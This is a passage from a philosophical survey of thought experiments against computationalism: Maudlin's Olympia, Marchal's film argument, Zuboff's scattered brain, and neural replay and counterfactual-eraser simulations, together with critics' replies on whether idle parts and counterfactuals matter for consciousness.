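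Maudlin imagines that a future scanner records every neuron in a person's brain on two occasions, and the recordings match exactly. Researchers would infer that the person had the same experience both times. A computationalist would first have to check whether someone had cut a connection between neurons between the recordings, even one that carried no signal during either. Maudlin thinks that taking this possibility seriously contradicts everything we know about the brain. But if every neuron fires in the same way, the person will also describe his experience in the same way, so no report could reveal a difference. The example shows what researchers would assume, which is weaker than evidence that the assumption is true.

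He also thinks computationalists need the intuition they would be giving up. They often argue that replacing neurons with silicon chips would leave the mind intact because the pattern of electrical activity stays the same. If an untouched piece of metal can remove a toothache, it is hard to be confident that the chips, or the doctor's artificial brain, would preserve the mind.

Maudlin doubts that computationalists could settle for explaining intelligence and understanding, which look more like capacities than toothaches do. Olympia could run the part of a program that solves a particular problem, and whether it had solved the problem intelligently or stupidly would then depend on whether the extra pieces of metal had been moved a few centimetres.

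### Zuboff's scattered brain

Olympia's advantage over the film is clearest in comparison with an older thought experiment. *The Story of a Brain*, a 1981 work of fiction by Zuboff, describes a young man whose body is rotting. Scientists keep his brain in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. After a drunken watchman splits the brain in two, the scientists consider joining the halves by wire or radio, but the signals would arrive too late. Instead, they attach "impulse cartridges" that play each half the signals it would have received from the other. A colleague named Cassander worries that they have removed the causal connection between the halves, and the others ask how either half could tell.

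The scientists then decide that the halves needn't run at the same time. Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant, and the neurons are spread across the galaxy. Then a man named Spoilar realises that if position, causal connection and identity don't matter, one neuron of each type firing once would provide every possible experience. Ordinary heads already contain such neurons, so the project is pointless. And if experience needs so little, he can learn almost nothing about the physical world from his own experiences, including the physiology that led him to this conclusion. He thinks the only way to avoid this is to keep some of Cassander's conditions.

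In Zuboff's story, a cartridge makes a neuron fire, much as Marchal's projector lights a gate. Maudlin argues that the story is no problem for computationalists, who can say that cutting the connections between neurons destroys the program. In an intact brain it may be true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not, but with a cartridge attached, B fires whatever A does. Maudlin doesn't discuss Marchal's film, but the same objection applies, because a gate lit by the projector doesn't depend on any other gate. The following table compares the machines when one trough or gate is in the wrong state.

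| Machine | During the recorded run | If one state is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Klara | Works out each step from the tape | Continues as the program requires |
| Film on broken gates | Light sets each gate | Continues as recorded |
| Olympia's arm alone | Arm sets each trough | Continues as recorded |
| Complete Olympia | Arm sets each trough | A copy of Klara takes over |
| Olympia with the extra metal | Arm sets each trough | A copy of Klara starts and jams |

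Later papers draw the same distinction. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) denies that a system is conscious if it merely "replays a movie" without checking at every step whether the run has gone off course. Olympia's floats perform such a check. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) distinguishes Olympia, whose inactive structure provides counterfactuals, from a replay, which has too few of them.

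### Does the film argument need Olympia?

Marchal has changed his mind about how much his argument depends on Maudlin's. In 2004, he based his sketch of the eighth step mainly on Olympia. He wrote that one can reduce the physical activity behind any experience as far as one likes, "even null" for a dream without inputs or outputs, and then restore the counterfactuals with inactive devices. Maudlin doesn't go that far, since Olympia's arm has to move and the water has to flow. His rule against counting a resting rock also excludes a machine that does nothing.

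By November 2008 Marchal had decided that "We don't need to refer to Maudlin". He had been planning a fourth post, but now thought the film argument was complete without it. He kept Olympia only to answer people who say that the film can't be conscious because it lacks counterfactuals. Adding idle backup circuits, which would take over if a gate departed from the recording, gives the film the counterfactuals without any additional activity. He called this technique "Olympization" and left the details as an exercise.

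Demski objected that if the idle material would be useful in other circumstances, then it is useful and we can't remove it. He compared it to knowledge that a person never uses. If a surgeon removed the neurons involved, the person's behaviour might not change, but the knowledge would be gone. Maudlin could accept this about knowledge, which a person can have while asleep, but deny it about a toothache, which happens at a particular time. Marchal answered that the idle material has no use in this run, so giving it a role means that experience no longer depends on the physical process, and Demski's position does require this.

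In 2009 Marchal repeated that the film gives the same result without raising the question of counterfactuals, because a film only describes a computation and lacks the logical relations between its steps. In the thread *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness* (Rudnyi, 2017), he told David Nyman that the film argument "somehow avoids" the issue by assuming that we already understand computation as a logical relation that needs nothing physical.

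A materialist has no reason to grant that assumption. The obvious difference between a computation and a mere description of one is that in a computation each state depends on the ones before it. By that standard, the film doesn't run the program. Maudlin designed Olympia to answer this objection, so Marchal's argument still depends on Maudlin's against an opponent who ties computation to counterfactuals. Olympia doesn't help against an opponent who insists on *active* causal links between the parts, a view close to Maudlin's own, because its idle copies add no such links.

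### Which claim to give up

Maudlin gives up the sufficiency condition. He thinks Olympia shows that running a program can't be enough for any kind of mind, but he allows that it may be necessary. He thinks a conscious system also needs physical activity that directly supports the counterfactuals, as in a brain, where the connections that carry the signals also determine what would have happened without those signals. To explain what is wrong with Olympia, he compares each blocked copy of Klara to a still frame of a film, and the passing arm to the projector's light. The arm creates an illusion of Klara at work, and he says computationalism provides no way to distinguish this illusion from the real thing.

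Marchal starts from computationalism and gives up physical supervenience. In a 2015 message, he said that he and Maudlin disagree about which to abandon, since both arguments show that the two are incompatible. Maudlin had considered giving up supervenience and thought it solved nothing, because the effect of the untouched metal would still be a mystery. Marchal avoids that mystery by denying that any machine produces the toothache. In 2004 he wrote that a pain felt at a certain place and time belongs to a type of computation that exists in arithmetic. On this view, a brain only makes it more likely that a consciousness can show itself to others around it. The untouched metal affects what Olympia could do for such a consciousness if something went wrong, but it can't create or destroy an experience.

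Getting from the failure of physical supervenience to arithmetic takes several more premises. One can reject physical supervenience and still tie experience to the whole machine, including its idle parts. Chris argued in 1999 that we must always consider the complete system. Marchal replied that Chris couldn't give up physical supervenience for Olympia and keep it for a normal brain, and that Marchal himself rejected it in every form. In 2004 he gave as his reason for rejecting it that only types of computation determine all their counterfactuals. But the gears, blocks and chains of a complete Olympia also determine what it would do on any tape. To exclude them, Marchal also needs the premise that inactive matter can't contribute to an experience.

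Standish considers another way to preserve a role for matter in consciousness. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so in some branches a float moves and a copy of Klara starts running. He concludes that the copies are then not inert, and that physical supervenience can survive. This wouldn't save ordinary physics from Marchal's argument, because such a multiverse is big enough to contain all human experiences, and Marchal's seventh step then applies without Olympia or the film. Standish's reply also depends on counting events in other branches as part of what Olympia does in ours, and Maudlin could reasonably refuse to count them.

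Marchal also has to show that computations in arithmetic can carry experience. Everything the Universal Dovetailer does corresponds to true statements of the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a machine can check P(n) for any given n. For example, P(n) could mean that n encodes a run of a certain program up to a certain state. Arithmetical realism makes such a statement true even if no machine exists, but its truth doesn't imply that anyone feels a toothache. Marchal denies that a film is conscious because it only describes a computation, so a critic can ask why a number that encodes a run isn't also just a description. He would answer that arithmetic contains the logical relations between the steps as well as the list of states. A materialist disputes that those relations are enough.

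If these computations are enough, Marchal still needs Church's thesis and the first seven steps to conclude that physics comes from them. Even then, matter might exist without explaining anything, so he drops it by Ockham's razor, the principle of not assuming more than an explanation needs. Peter Jones had objected on the list that only a computation running on fundamental matter can be conscious. In the thread that Rudnyi began, Marchal compared this to the position of a creationist who accepts the evidence for evolution and then adds that God was needed to make it possible. The comparison is fair if arithmetic accounts for experience without matter, which Jones denied.

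## Replies: whether idle parts and missing causes matter

Maudlin's argument works only if Olympia runs the toothache program. If Olympia doesn't run it, a computationalist can say that Olympia has no toothache with or without its idle copies of Klara, so the untouched piece of metal doesn't stop one.

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replies that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Klara meets this condition because the water in a trough affects what its gears do next. Olympia's arm fails because it would make the same movements over any row of troughs. The film also fails if we treat the saved starting state of Alice's circuit as its input, because the projector lights the gates regardless of that state.

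A defender of Maudlin could point to Olympia's floats. When a latch opens over a correctly filled trough, the float stays still because the water holds it at the right level. The tape therefore affects the run by keeping a copy of Klara from starting. Barnes needs the word "active" to exclude this sort of influence, but it is hard to specify which influences are active. In Marchal's circuit of NOR gates, a missing signal can matter as much as a signal, so Barnes has to count that absence as a cause while excluding the motionless float.

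In a later reply, *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein grants that Olympia computes but denies that it does so as a Turing machine. Alan Turing's oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also get answers from an "oracle", which finds them by some means outside the machine's own operation. Klein counts machines that merely reproduce a stored series of changes as oracle machines, even if they would behave like Turing machines when something went differently. He identifies a machine's basic operations by asking where somebody could intervene in it. If you change what Klara reads, Klara itself works out a different next step, whereas if you change a trough in Olympia, the arm stops and another machine takes over.

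Klein's 2018 chapter, *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"*, describes Maudlin's target as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. If Olympia isn't a Turing machine, it isn't a counterexample, and the same reasoning rules out the film. But this reply abandons Maudlin's account of running a program, under which a machine only has to respond correctly to every tape. It also leaves mixed cases unresolved, such as Heath's Game of Life creature, which has half its cells computed and half looked up. The creature is an oracle machine for half its brain, but we can't infer what it feels from that classification.

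### A toothache without a program

Valerie Gray Hardcastle denies that the bare arm must be unconscious. In *Conscious Computations* (1993), she imagines a machine that multiplies whole numbers using tanks and a hose. The water level in a tank represents a number, and an empty tank represents zero. If the machine only ever receives pairs that include a zero, all it does is knock out stoppers. It then seems to compute a constant function, and we can call it a multiplier only if we attach idle tanks and floats for the other cases. She says Maudlin's reasoning would therefore rule out any computational theory of multiplication, a conclusion nobody believes.

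Hardcastle concludes that Maudlin has confused a particular computation with a program. Multiplying five by zero depends only on what the tanks do at the time, whereas running the multiplication program also depends on what they would do with other numbers. Similarly, a toothache depends on present activity, but being a conscious system requires the capacity for other experiences. The arm therefore has the toothache without being a conscious system. She accepts that if the wind blew the leaves in her yard into the pattern of her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have her experience.

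On this reply, the extra metal stops Olympia from running the program but doesn't affect the toothache. The reply also implies that replaying the film produces a dream. It preserves physical supervenience but little of computationalism, because if a toothache requires only the right output for the input actually received, it makes no difference which program produced that output. Maudlin added his necessity condition to rule this out. The multiplication example is also less worrying than it looks. We can say that a machine stuck at zero isn't multiplying without leaving anything unexplained, because there is no experience of multiplying at 12:05.

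### Letting idle parts count

Other critics reject physical supervenience. Chris Maloney, the list member who objected to Olympia in 1999, thought the principle was probably true of human brains but false of Olympia, and credited Jacques Mallah with the point that what a system computes depends on all its parts. Maloney also complained that Maudlin would have to show that physical processes can never carry out a computation. This complaint is mistaken because Maudlin agrees that Olympia runs the program and denies only that running it is enough to produce a toothache.

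Anaesthesia gives some reason to think that idle parts don't matter. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of objections to digital consciousness, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) repeat Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This is not very close to evidence, but the debate has little that comes closer. Testing the point would require a drug that disabled only the silent neurons, and the patient would behave the same way whatever she felt.

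Mallah's 2007 paper, *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, sets a more specific condition than having idle parts. It distinguishes a machine that checks at each step whether it has been derailed from one that merely replays a movie, and denies that the second is conscious. The denial rests on Mallah's view, stated in a 2014 paper, that a system implements a computation if the structure and dynamics of some part of it resemble those that define the computation. In a replay, the next state doesn't depend on the present one, so only the list of states resembles the computation. In a machine that checks itself, whether the run continues depends on the present state at every step.

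The film fails this test because the broken gates send nothing back to the projector. Olympia passes because of its floats. It seems to pass even with the extra metal in place, since a float would still detect a wrong water level and stop the arm, although the copy of Klara would then jam. If a toothache requires only such a check, adding the metal doesn't remove the toothache. Maudlin's rusty chains are a harder case because once every chain is too weak to pull anything, a moving float has no effect and the check is gone, although nothing in the recorded run has changed.

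In a 2008 paper, Klein tries to keep both computationalism and the link between experience and activity. He explains computing in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when dropped. On this theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs without having the parts it would need for others. If we remove the registers that Marchal's machine never uses, the same episode of computing still occurs, and an episode of experience can accompany it.

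On this theory, Olympia's copies of Klara are superfluous, so it shouldn't matter whether we add them, jam them or let their chains rust. Presumably neither the bare arm nor the complete machine has a toothache, because the water in one trough does nothing to bring about the arm's next movement. The gates under Marchal's projector don't affect each other either.

Gary Bartlett argued in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience: Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2012) that Klein's solution fails. The title refers to a dilemma about whether computing requires sensitivity to input. If it doesn't, rocks and pails of water may compute too, perhaps even the computations that suffice for a mind. If it does, a computational theory makes experience depend on what would have happened with different input, whereas experience seems to depend on what does happen.

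Klein's phrase "some but not all possible inputs" leaves open how many inputs a machine must get right. A replay gets exactly one right. If one is enough, the film runs Alice's program. If more are needed, Klein has to say how many, and why inputs the machine never receives should affect a toothache now. He could answer that we should ask whether the parts now at work would pass a change on to each other, rather than count inputs. That seems to be the right question, but it again depends on counterfactuals, this time about the active parts.

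### Branches where the copies start

Standish replies that copies of Klara do start running in other branches of the multiverse. This requires the contents of the troughs to differ between branches. He argues that a program that receives one input in this branch receives different inputs in others, and that noise and errors produce the alternatives for a program with no input. He also doubts that dreams are free of input, because random synaptic activity feeds them.

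He applies this to Olympia, but it also helps with the film. If "physical activity" includes every branch, the original dream and its replay have different activity. In branches where a gate misfires, the other gates respond during the dream, but during the replay the film keeps playing regardless. The extra metal also changes the activity, because it jams a gear in some branches. Physical supervenience then allows all these cases to differ in experience.

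Standish doesn't think this preserves matter as an explanation of physics, because a multiverse that contains every human experience is big enough for step 7 of Marchal's argument. By the Church-Turing thesis, it makes no difference what hardware runs the computations that determine what we should expect to observe. Standish calls this the "Turing curtain". Consciousness can depend on something physical behind the curtain, but the nature of that thing explains nothing about the physics we observe. He thinks that if there is only one universe and it is too small to run the dovetailer, computationalism and physical supervenience really do conflict, and anyone who keeps physical supervenience must refuse the doctor.

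But the branches of a quantum multiverse have weights, given by a formula called the Born rule, and a materialist can say that these weights are facts about matter. We can't work out which experiences to expect just from the fact that every experience occurs somewhere. To do without the physical weights, Standish would have to derive the weights from computations alone. In a 2007 paper, Mallah tries the less ambitious task of deriving the Born rule by counting the computations that the quantum wavefunction performs, and even there the derivation remains the central problem. Mallah writes that if the counting gave probabilities that experiments rule out, we would need either new physics or a new philosophy of mind.

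### Replaying a whole brain

In 2022 the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum examined replay in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, starting from Zuboff's story rather than Marchal's film. They imagine a participant who presses a button when she sees a green light, while equipment records every action potential in her brain. (Action potentials are the electrical spikes neurons use to signal each other.) Electrodes then force each neuron to repeat its recorded voltage, overriding any input from its neighbours. The neurons that move her finger fire as well, so she presses the button again.

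Next, the experimenters replace the normal receptors with light-sensitive ones and use light to block every synapse. The firing stays the same because the electrodes already determine every spike. Then surgeons cut out the participant's visual cortex, keep it alive and replay its activity outside her head. Further cuts leave single neurons scattered across the world. At each stage, the reader is asked whether she still sees green. Anyone who says yes at first because they think firing alone causes consciousness has no reason to change their answer at a later stage.

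Gidon and colleagues use the case to test scientific theories of consciousness. They think a scattered brain could be conscious under a theory that requires certain neurons to fire, such as Francis Crick and Christof Koch's. They think the same of recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback between areas of the cortex, because electrodes can reproduce the spikes that feedback would have caused. Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field rule out consciousness only once the surgeons move the tissue. Integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by all the possible causal interactions within a system, rules it out as soon as the replay begins. The group's own dendritic integration theory does not settle the case.

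They ask whether it would be *ad hoc* for a theory to now add a requirement of cause and effect between neurons. It hardly would be for recurrent processing theory, since feedback already means that one area influences another. They also point out that replaying the activity of heart cells would still pump blood, and ask why the brain should be different. Pumping is an effect of the heart on the blood, and the replay preserves it, just as it preserves the pressing of the button. But if consciousness depends on how neurons affect each other, a replay could preserve all the brain's effects on the body without preserving consciousness.

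Gidon and colleagues call the replay a "plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out whether activity or causation matters. It is hard to see how it could be decisive, because the participant presses the button whatever she feels, and if the replay leaves her brain as the original run did, she will remember a green light, as Alice remembers her exam. They also suggest studying blind patients who see through electrodes in the visual cortex. If causation between neurons matters, adding electrodes beyond some point should make vision worse. But as Papaioannou's version of Alice shows, if the stimulated region sends the usual signals to the rest of the brain, the patient will report seeing normally.

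### A device that does nothing

The 2025 paper by the same three, *Does neural computation feel like something?*, moves from neural activity to computation and uses a computer simulation. Five model cortical neurons, a to e, form a ring in which each receives signals from the three before it. Two input nodes connect an artificial eye to neurons a and b. Green light switches on both nodes and makes all five neurons fire. Red light reaches only b and blue light only a, and neither makes the rest fire. The network stands in for whatever computation the reader thinks is conscious, though nobody claims that the network itself is.

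The replay device is a simulated voltage clamp. It measures each neuron's voltage, compares it with the recording made under green light, and injects current only to correct a difference.

| Light | Clamp | Injected current | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | None | All five |
| Red | Off | None | Only b |
| None | Replays green | Replaces the signals from both nodes | All five |
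| Red | Replays green | Replaces the signal from the missing node | All five |
| Green | Replays green | None | All five |

In the last case, the light and the recording match, so the clamp has nothing to correct and the neurons drive each other as usual. But with the clamp on, a different light would produce the same result, which is why Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser". If the computation needed for the experience includes what would have happened under other light, switching on the clamp changes that computation and may end the experience of green, although it does nothing to the neurons.

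Like Maudlin's extra metal, the clamp would interfere if something went differently, but in fact it doesn't. The 2025 version has one clear advantage. Barnes and Klein can say that Olympia's arm doesn't run the program in the right way, but here the green light is an active cause and the neurons do their own work. (This relies on an account of causation in terms of mechanisms. On a simple counterfactual account, neuron a no longer causes b to fire, because the clamp would have made b fire anyway.)

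Maudlin's version is better in another respect. His metal is inactive, while the clamp measures and compares throughout the run. If we count the clamp as part of the system, switching it on changes the system's activity as well as its computation, so physical supervenience allows the experience to change. If we count only the brain, its activity stays the same, but so do its neurons' tendencies to affect each other. The paradox arises only if we include the clamp when we consider the computation but exclude it when we consider the activity. Gidon and colleagues argue that the clamp belongs to the computation because it makes some states unreachable. But when they discuss integrated information theory, they leave it out of the neural network because it responds much faster than neurons and reacts to small changes in voltage, not only to spikes. These differences show only that the clamp isn't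 a neuron. If it is part of the computation, its activity should count too. Maudlin's metal avoids this objection because it is inactive wherever we draw the boundary.

On Klein's account of dispositions, a computationalist should probably say that the clamped neurons keep their own dispositions and that the clamp would only prevent them from showing. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if you dropped it. Gidon and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals", which are built into the brain's tissue and which nobody can erase without physically changing the brain. They offer this as an alternative to computationalism, but an artificial brain's circuits have built-in dispositions too.

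In living tissue the clamp would never be completely inactive. Random molecular noise differs from one run to the next, so the clamp would have to cancel the new noise and restore the recorded noise. It would inject no current at all only in the simulation.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma offer computationalists a more exact way to describe what a replay lacks. They compare systems by how every internal part would respond if another part were changed. Their toy machine has two binary variables, x and y, and an input u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old x and u differ and 0 otherwise. The machine outputs x. If it starts with x = 0 and y = 1 and u stays at 0, it outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If y starts at 0 instead, it outputs only zeros. A device that plays back the first sequence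 outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 in both cases, so it doesn't have the same structure.

A clamp set to the first sequence would push y back to 1, so the clamped machine would also fail the comparison, even on a run in which nobody touched y. But Kanai and Ma count only causal processes within the system's boundary, so we can't apply their test to the clamp until we decide whether it lies inside. Their main result, that a simulation with the right causal structure is conscious, also assumes that consciousness depends on that structure. Maudlin's extra metal gives us some reason to doubt this assumption.

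Gidon and colleagues conclude from their simulation that the risk with AI is attributing consciousness to machines that lack it, not failing to recognise it in machines that have it. Their argument doesn't support this, because they say the eraser would work equally well on cultured neurons and, in principle, on a human brain, so it shows nothing specific to silicon. A survey by Campero and colleagues, also co-written by Aru, lists the problem of counterfactuals among the objections to computationalism that don't directly rule out consciousness in a digital system.
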